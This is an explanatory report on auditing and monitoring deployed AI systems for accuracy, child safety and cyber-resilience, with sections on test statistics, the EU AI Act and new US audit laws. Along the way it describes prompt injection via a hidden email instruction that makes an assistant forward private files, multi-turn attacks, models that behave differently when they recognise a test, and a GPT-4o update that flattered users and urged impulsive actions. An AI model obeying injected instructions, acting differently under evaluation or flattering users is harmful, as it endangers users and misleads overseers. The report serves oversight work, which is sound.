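# Auditing and monitoring AI systems after release: accuracy, child safety and cyber-resilience

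## What auditing and monitoring after release mean

Companies test AI systems before releasing them. Monitoring after release means repeatedly measuring how a system behaves while people are using it, and auditing means formally examining the system or the company that runs it. Other industries have long done something similar. Drug makers and regulators, for example, track side effects for years after a medicine goes on sale, because trials before approval miss some of them. In AI, the practice is new and uneven. According to 2025 figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), fewer than half of organisations actively monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a change over time in inputs, behaviour or error rate), and 9% of small firms did.

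Such checks can cover anything from speed to fairness. Accuracy, child safety and cyber-resilience matter for almost every public chatbot or assistant, and each needs its own kind of test.

### The model and the deployed system

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. People use it as part of a deployed system, which also includes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, memory, tools the model can call and an interface. The company that offers this system to users is the operator. A bank with a chatbot on its website is an operator even if it rents the model from somebody else.

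A deployed system can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning before each answer, because long waits made the screen look frozen. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added an instruction that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it, but when engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and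 ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had undone or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The changes never affected developers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface, so an auditor who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

### Monitoring, audits and outcome tests

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system in at least partial working use. Usually the operator does the measuring, which produces a series of figures, such as the share of sampled answers that were wrong each week.

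An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For example, monitoring might show an error rate of 3% in May, while an audit would establish whether the operator's public claim of "under 5%" is true, for which version of the system and on what evidence.

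Audits depend on monitoring in two ways. First, monitoring supplies the records that audits use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Second, monitoring is needed to tell when an audit finding no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it lapses.

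*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own, and compares proactive monitoring to routine quality control of medical imaging equipment. In the Claude Code case, user reports eventually led Anthropic to the faults, but the company struggled at first to tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. A nine-year-old is much less likely to file a report than those users, who were programmers and could describe what had gone wrong.

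People use "auditing" and "monitoring" loosely. At a workshop that Rao and colleagues ran, one participant asked what the difference was between monitoring and an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research on AI audits, notes that work called auditing often lacks the independent oversight that auditing traditionally requires. The word "audited" on a product page therefore means little unless the reader knows who did the audit and which criteria they used.

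Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term "audit" both to reviews of a model's performance and to reviews of a company's compliance with policies and standards. A controls audit checks whether the operator has the required processes and follows them. These might include a written policy on minors, staff who review reports, and a log of every change to the filters. An outcome test measures what the system actually does. For example, a tester might write as a thirteen-year-old, ask for things the policy forbids, and count how often the system supplies them.

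*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring process-oriented auditing, through its rules on governance, documentation and logs. Good processes are worth having, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) states that audits of governance alone cannot validate filters or monitoring systems. Outcome tests show how the system answered certain prompts on certain days, but they reveal little about whether the operator would notice the next failure.

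### Accuracy, child safety and cyber-resilience

Accuracy is the extent to which a system gives correct answers to the questions its users actually ask. A typical failure is a customer-service chatbot that misstates its company's terms. Williams and Scurrell's documented harms include one such case, in which the company was legally bound by the chatbot's mistake.

Child safety is the extent to which a system avoids harming users under 18, including those it has not identified as children. How dangerous an answer is depends partly on who receives it. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a suggestion most adults would have recognised as absurd. Williams and Scurrell argue that many harms arise in the same way, because developers implicitly assume an adult user when they evaluate their systems, while children up to about twelve cannot reliably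 judge a chatbot to be a fallible commercial product. Theirs is a position paper, and several of its cases are allegations from lawsuits.

Cyber-resilience is the ability to resist attack, notice it, limit the damage and recover. In a typical failure, an attacker emails a user whose AI assistant reads their messages. The email contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, and the assistant follows it as though the user had typed it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Williams and Scurrell cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into working AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025.

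Resisting attacks is only part of resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the resilience of societies into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting, and much the same stages apply to a single product. A system that blocks 99 attacks in 100 still has poor resilience if its operator takes a month to discover the one that got through.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

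Before release, testers mostly work in controlled settings, with questions they thought of themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in July 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models are also increasingly likely to recognise a task as a test, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

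Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in fifty. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of seeing a safe answer, and a tester who asks ten times still has about an 82% chance (0.98<sup>10</sup>) of seeing only safe answers. If 100,000 people each ask the question once, about 2,000 get the dangerous answer. The answers vary even though the system stays the same, so one odd reply is poor evidence that a system has changed. Telling a real change from random variation takes statistics.

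But deployed systems do change, and so do the people who use and attack them.

The most direct cause is the operator. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The standard tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which a small share of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the other results were positive. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began a full rollback,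 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes each seemed beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The case shows the risk of treating user approval as a measure of accuracy or safety. It also shows why an audit must record dates, since GPT-4o had already received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name.

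Users change as well. In the same account, OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Test questions about coding and general knowledge would not have covered that use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that people adjust their behaviour in response to a system's output, and that one model may serve both teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software. When the mix of users shifts, an average score from last year no longer represents the people using the system.

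Long conversations and memory change a model's replies even without an update. At each turn the model receives the conversation so far, and in some products also stored notes about the user, so the fortieth question comes with far more text than a one-question test includes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies, which carries errors forward. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) examines real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. It also cites research in which performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions for a task arrived over several turns. The decline can be steeper when users deliberately pressure the model. In one run with a Llama model in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies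 fell from nearly all to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its own product in August 2025, when it said that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). For example, OpenAI said, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. In May 2026 the company announced safety updates for risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. The evidence on memory is weaker, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

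Finally, attackers can practise on the released product. If one phrasing fails, they can try another, and they share what works. Williams and Scurrell also cite CrowdStrike's finding that attackers had weaponised 42% of exploited vulnerabilities before public disclosure. A test built from published attacks could not have included attacks on those vulnerabilities. Defences can also be too narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* cites work in which attacks spread over several turns succeeded against defences that had withstood single messages.

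### NIST AI 800-4 and its six categories

The fullest survey of this field so far is the report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

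Its main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for acting on deviations. Reliable correct answers for checking a live system often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. These findings are evidence about what practitioners find difficult, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how well any monitoring method works. Their literature search stopped in June 2025.

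The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column shows where accuracy, child safety and cyber-resilience fit, since they are not categories of their own.

| NIST category | Guiding question | Where the three properties fall |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Accuracy; whether protections for children still work |
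| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Cyber-resilience: keeping or restoring service |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Accuracy: whether users can spot errors. Child safety: flattery, dependence |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Cyber-resilience; misuse that harms children |
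| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Legal duties on all three |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Child safety: effects on learning and friendships |

Accuracy falls mostly under functionality and cyber-resilience mostly under security, but child safety doesn't fit in a single category. One workshop participant remarked that knowing who is actually using a system, children included, "changes the stakes", and this applies to nearly every row of the table. Much of child safety falls under human factors, which came up proportionally more among participants than in the published papers. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the area is underexplored.

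Because of this spread, an operator that assigns each category to a different team can miss a serious problem. For example, a thirteen-year-old might confide in a chatbot every night for three months and grow steadily more dependent on it. If the filters worked, the service stayed up and no attacker was involved, the teams responsible for those things would all report normal results.

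## Writing a testable requirement and sizing the test

An operator might promise that its chatbot "gives a clear crisis referral when a child expresses suicidal thoughts". Two careful auditors could test this promise and reach opposite verdicts, because it does not specify what makes a referral clear, which users count as children or how often the chatbot may fail. Someone has to settle these points in writing before a tester sends the first probe, which is a prompt or conversation written to test the live system.

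Evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurement was valid, according to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on a NIST research blog.

When the criteria for a test are unsettled, two parties can draw different conclusions from the same data. This happened in the dispute over COMPAS, software used in the US criminal justice system to predict reoffending. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica looked at false positives (people rated as risky who did not reoffend) and found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group.

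Both can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 10% of those labelled low-risk do, so each label implies the same risk in either group. This requires the software to label 80 people high-risk in group A and 20 in group B. It then wrongly flags 32 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend (64%), but only 8 of the 80 in B (10%). More data wouldn't settle which figure matters, so an auditor has to choose and defend the criterion beforehand.

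Safety is harder to define precisely than fairness. For fairness, American regulation offers the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety work still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

### The six parts of a requirement

A testable requirement specifies six things. The right-hand column turns the crisis-referral promise into one that an auditor could test.

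| Part | Question | Crisis-referral example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What should the system do? | Urge the child to seek help now, and name a crisis service that works where the child lives |
| Users and situations | For whom, and when? | English-speaking users aged 10 to 17 in the UK; direct and indirect statements; early in a conversation and after 30 or more messages |
| Version | Which system exactly? | The public mobile app on default settings, 1 to 14 March, with the model, system prompt and filter versions on record |
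| Pass rule | When does one conversation pass? | The first reply after the child's statement contains both elements and nothing that discourages seeking help; an error message or no reply is a fail |
| Threshold | What share must pass? | At least 95% |
| Confidence | How sure must the auditor be? | The whole 95% confidence interval lies at or above the threshold |

The behaviour and the pass rule are easy to confuse. The behaviour is what the operator should aim for, while graders use the pass rule to decide borderline cases, such as a reply that gives the right telephone number below six paragraphs of general advice. Graders make mistakes even with a good rule, and the calculations below don't include that error.

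The second row needs more work than it may seem to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer must consider a system's unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use, and finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Some eleven-year-olds will use an app even if its terms set a minimum age of 13. A child may also say that the suicidal thoughts belong to a friend or to a character in a story. The auditor has to decide whether the test should include such conversations and, if so, write enough of them.

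### What a hostile reader could dispute

The threshold is the choice most open to challenge. At 95%, one child in twenty may get no proper referral, which would be 500 children a month if 10,000 confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot each month. The figure is a judgement about how much failure is tolerable, and the auditor should state who made it and why. An operator could object that 95% is too strict, because some indirect statements are so ambiguous that even a trained counsellor would miss one in twenty.

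A single threshold also treats all failures alike. Leaving out a telephone number and encouraging a child to self-harm both break the pass rule above, but nobody would accept a system that encouraged self-harm in five of 100 conversations. That failure needs a separate requirement with a far lower limit.

The mix of test conversations can determine whether the chatbot meets the threshold. Suppose it passes 99% of the time when a child speaks directly and 70% of the time when the child only hints. If 80% of the test conversations are direct, the overall rate is 93.2%. If 90% are direct, it is 96.1%, which moves the same chatbot from below the threshold to above it. An auditor can base the mix on the operator's records of real conversations, if these are available, or set a threshold for each type. Separate thresholds are harder to manipulate, but each type then needs a sample large enough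 to be judged separately.

A critic might also ask whether the test supports the operator's claim. Keller and colleagues call this construct validity, and their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a score for answering maths problems. A test of referrals doesn't show that children called the service or that the chatbot is safe for children in distress, so the published claim should cover only what the test measured.

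### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the auditor runs 100 different conversations and 93 pass. That is below the required 95%, but another 100 might have produced 96 passes. The auditor wants to know the true pass rate, the share that would pass if the auditor could run every conversation the requirement covers. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that rate. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests.

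The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, suits pass rates well. If *p* is the observed share of passes, *n* the number of conversations and *z* equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 93 passes in 100, the interval is centred on 91.4% with a margin of 5.2 points, so it runs from about 86% to 97%. This range includes the 95% threshold, so an auditor who reported either a pass or a failure would be overstating the evidence. With 930 passes in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 91% to 94%. All of it is below 95%, so the system fails.

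A simpler textbook formula gives the interval as the observed share plus or minus *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is unreliable near 100%, where safety results tend to fall. If a system passes in all 100 test conversations, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is about 96% to 100%.

The formula can also run backwards, to show before testing starts which results would settle the question. For a 95% threshold:

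| Different conversations | Passes that show at least 95% | Undecided | Passes that show less than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91 to 99 | 90 or fewer |
| 300 | 293 or more | 278 to 292 | 277 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 964 or more | 937 to 963 | 936 or fewer |
| 3,000 | 2,874 or more | 2,827 to 2,873 | 2,826 or fewer |

With 100 conversations, only a perfect score demonstrates 95%, so a test of that size is nearly useless for showing that a good system meets the threshold. The number of conversations needed depends on how far the system's true rate is from the threshold. A four-in-five chance of demonstrating 95% takes about 800 conversations if the true rate is 97%, and about 3,500 if it is 96%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many conversations.

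The choice of confidence rule can also be disputed. The two-sided interval used here allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. An auditor who only wants to know whether the system clears the threshold might use a one-sided rule, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. A result of 99 passes in 100 is enough under the one-sided rule but not under the two-sided one. Either rule is acceptable if the auditor chooses it before seeing the result. The auditor also shouldn't keep adding conversations until the total clears the threshold. If the auditor wants the option of a larger second round, the plan should fix its size in advance.

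### Showing that a failure is rare

The auditor hopes to see none of the worst failures, such as encouraging a child to self-harm, but seeing none does not show that the rate is zero. If the system fails at a rate *f*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident after *n* tests without a failure that the failure rate is below that value.

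If an auditor runs 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large service, because it would allow up to 100 failures in every 100,000 conversations of the kind tested.

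The rule of three is a poor approximation for very small samples. For ten tests with no failures, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The rule is also one-sided, and the two-sided Wilson interval gives a limit nearer 3.8/*n*, so a requirement for rare failures also has to specify the method.

Random testing is impractical for very rare failures. An auditor can instead concentrate on the kinds of conversation most likely to go wrong. This is a good way to find failures, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter them.

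### Why repeats of one prompt are not independent tests

The calculations above assume that each of the 3,000 conversations is an independent draw from the situations in the requirement. They do not apply if the tester sends 30 prompts 100 times each, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the chatbot understands "I want to die" once, it will probably understand it the next 99 times, but the tester learns nothing from those repeats about how it handles a child who writes "everyone would be better off without me".

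A standard correction, the design effect, estimates the loss. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *r* measures how alike those replies are in passing or failing, from 0 (no more alike than replies to different prompts) to 1 (always the same). With 100 prompts, ten replies each and an *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. If 930 pass, the interval now runs from about 88% to 96%, so the result, which looked like a clear failure in the previous calculation, is inconclusive.

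Tests made by changing only the child's name, age and school in one template are near-copies, so they are not independent of each other. Successive replies within one conversation are also related. Repeating the same prompt is still useful for finding how much the answer varies. A sensible plan uses most of the test runs on different conversations, then repeats a small number of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires and leaves open

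Legal duties, like promises, need to be turned into testable requirements. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on accuracy and cyber-resilience. Article 15 covers how well a system must perform, and Article 72 covers monitoring after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Both apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of these systems. Annex III of the Act covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. Annex I covers systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A companion chatbot does not become high-risk merely because children use it. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The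 provider will often be the operator.

*Article 15*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance through backup plans. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it as inputs. The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that make the model err.

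Article 15 does not specify an accuracy level, a pass rule, a sample size or a degree of confidence. The provider chooses the metric, the test questions and the level it declares. If it declares 90% accuracy, an auditor can check whether the figure is true but cannot tell from Article 15 alone whether 90% is "appropriate". The European Commission's task under the article is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

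Article 72 is just as open, leaving the provider to decide how many conversations to sample, how often and against what measure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies with requirements such as Article 15. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks.

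The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the dates. The earlier dates for Article 15 come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Provision | Current date | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 72, monitoring duty | 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone its chapter | – |
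| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 | Binding template due by 2 February 2026 |

The entry for Article 72 is less certain than it looks, because the requirements that a provider is supposed to monitor do not apply yet, and neither do most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It is hard to see what an authority could enforce before December 2027, although Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from a tracker of digital regulation, also treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for Annex I systems.

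A system already on the market when the postponed rules take effect comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The version record in a requirement can therefore become legal evidence of whether and when the design changed.

Providers will also have less official help with their plans than the Act first envisaged. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template with a list of required elements, but now has to issue only guidance that includes a template (*Chapter IX*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which shows the old and new wording). The amending law describes this template as voluntary, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

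Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's Luxembourg fact sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), they had published the quality management standard but were still developing those on risk management and cybersecurity. Even when finished, the standards may not set thresholds. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft on accuracy that is "not specific to any particular sector", and such a general standard can hardly set the right error rate for both a CV filter and a medical device. Galisai (2026) recommends that general standards define the process and the evidence,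 and that separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria.

A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so an auditor should ask whether the provider is relying on that Act or on Article 15 directly.

One duty that directly concerns children already applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned supplying a system that generates child sexual abuse material if that is its purpose, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This wording also needs the six parts. Somebody has to decide how many attempts, by what sort of user, make an outcome reproducible, and how rarely those attempts must succeed for a safeguard to be adequate.

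### When to audit again

Article 72 sets no frequency, so the audit plan has to specify one. The main options are to audit at fixed intervals, continuously, or whenever something changes.

Audits at fixed intervals are easy to budget for and hard for an operator to evade, and readers can compare their results from year to year. They are bad at catching short-lived faults. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A one-day audit held once a year, on a date unrelated to the release, would have had a 1.4% chance of falling within those days, and a quarterly audit about 5%. Yearly audits do catch lasting faults, but if a fault begins at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average.

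Continuous auditing, which Vadlamani and colleagues favour, shortens the wait. They treat auditing as a statistical problem of repeatedly estimating the risk that a system is breaking its constraints, with stated uncertainty. An operator that grades 35 different conversations a day has about 1,000 after four weeks, enough for a margin of about one and a half percentage points either way. But a rolling four-week figure is slow to reflect changes. A week after a bad update, three-quarters of the conversations in the figure still come from the old version, so the operator needs to separate results by version as well as by date. Daily checking also produces more false alarms unless the method accounts for repeated looks at the data.

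A change-triggered audit starts when the operator alters the system. It focuses effort where faults are most likely to appear and makes their cause easier to find. Its success depends on which changes trigger it. In the Claude Code case, a list of triggers limited to new models would have missed all three harmful changes. The list should also include changes to the system prompt, filters, memory, tools, default settings and any age checks. An outside auditor needs the operator to announce these changes, and the operator needs its model supplier to do the same.

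Even a complete list of triggers for retesting covers only changes the operator makes. New attacks, an influx of younger users or a new slang term for self-harm can make last month's result obsolete without any update to the system. For a chatbot that many children use, a reasonable plan would combine a full test of 1,000 or more conversations every year and after each major change, a shorter fixed set after each minor change, and a small daily sample in between.

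## Who may audit, and what access they need

The operator's own staff, a firm the operator hires, a public authority, or researchers acting on their own initiative could carry out the yearly test described above. These auditors differ in what they can see and how freely they can publish a bad result.

Access comes in three broad levels. With black-box access, a tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs, as any user does. Grey-box access adds some internal records, such as conversation logs, the system prompt or the history of changes. White-box access adds the numbers that make up the model's network and a view of the network's activity while it produces an answer.

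The level of access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. Black-box access is enough to count wrong answers to a fixed list of questions, but an auditor needs logs to choose questions that resemble the ones users ask. An outsider can show that an attack works, but not how long the operator's staff took to notice the last one. In the Claude Code case, users noticed the decline, but finding its causes required the change history. For most questions about a chatbot's accuracy or its treatment of children, logs and change records are probably more useful to an auditor than the model's internals.

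### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, all year | Low, but higher if it reports to the board | Knows the product well; may share its colleagues' assumptions | Whatever the board grants |
| Paid outside firm | What the contract or a law provides, often for a few weeks | Moderate, because the client pays | Varies widely; the trade is young | Mostly contractual |
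| Regulator | Records it can demand by law | High | Often short of technical staff | The strongest |
| Researchers and campaign groups | Usually only the public product and published documents | High, though they may have aims of their own | Often deep in a narrow field | None |

Internal audit is useful despite its low independence. An internal audit team is a standing team that checks the work of other teams and reports to the board of directors, so the managers it examines can't quietly drop its findings. It can read logs every week, question engineers without negotiating a contract, and return a month later to see whether a repair worked. An outside firm that visits once a year can do little of this. But the team's members still depend on the company for their careers, and the public has little reason to believe a favourable report from them. An operator that wants to find its own faults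 should have an internal audit team, but it also needs an outside auditor if it wants others to trust a published claim.

Outside auditors vary in how independent they are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Most third-party audits of algorithms today belong in that third grade. The highest grade is for an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and that has access rights it can enforce.

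### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditors should also report how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can support, so a high level doesn't mean the company is safe.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; speaks mainly to one system's properties | The peak of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
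| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, wider look at company-level risks | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If an operator gave its auditor a misleading selection of conversation logs, an AAL-1 audit might not detect it. Even at AAL-2, the auditor can't rule out serious deception.

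Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. This deeper access could expose trade secrets, so part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly.

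The proposal covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. A small companion app might fall outside it, but its recommendation that auditors state what they took on trust works for any audit. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably benefit from more demand for audits.

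### Illinois and California write audits into law

During 2026, Illinois and California passed four laws on outside audits of AI.

| Law | Main effect | Who it covers | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit by an independent third party | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates "independent verification organisations" | Auditors that apply; companies need not hire one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
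| California AB 1405 | Public registry; ban on unregistered auditors | Auditors who check controls needed for compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Compulsory child safety audit, repeated every two years | Operators that allow children to use companion chatbots, with a revenue exemption until 2032 | First audit by 1 January 2029 |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It resembles earlier laws in California and New York that make large developers publish how they manage risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly compliance audit as the significant step beyond those laws. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

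*SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois audits. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

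These audits will reveal little about accuracy or child safety. The Illinois law centres on a framework that each developer writes for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity, but a developer could comply fully while its chatbot gave children bad advice or misstated the law to adults.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering with the California Government Operations Agency. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), an applicant supplies its credentials, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but does not have to pass an examination.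 The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or accept a client if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the client during it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following those of their own profession. Every other auditor's report must list the audit's limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access, and this list will often be the most useful part for an outside reader.

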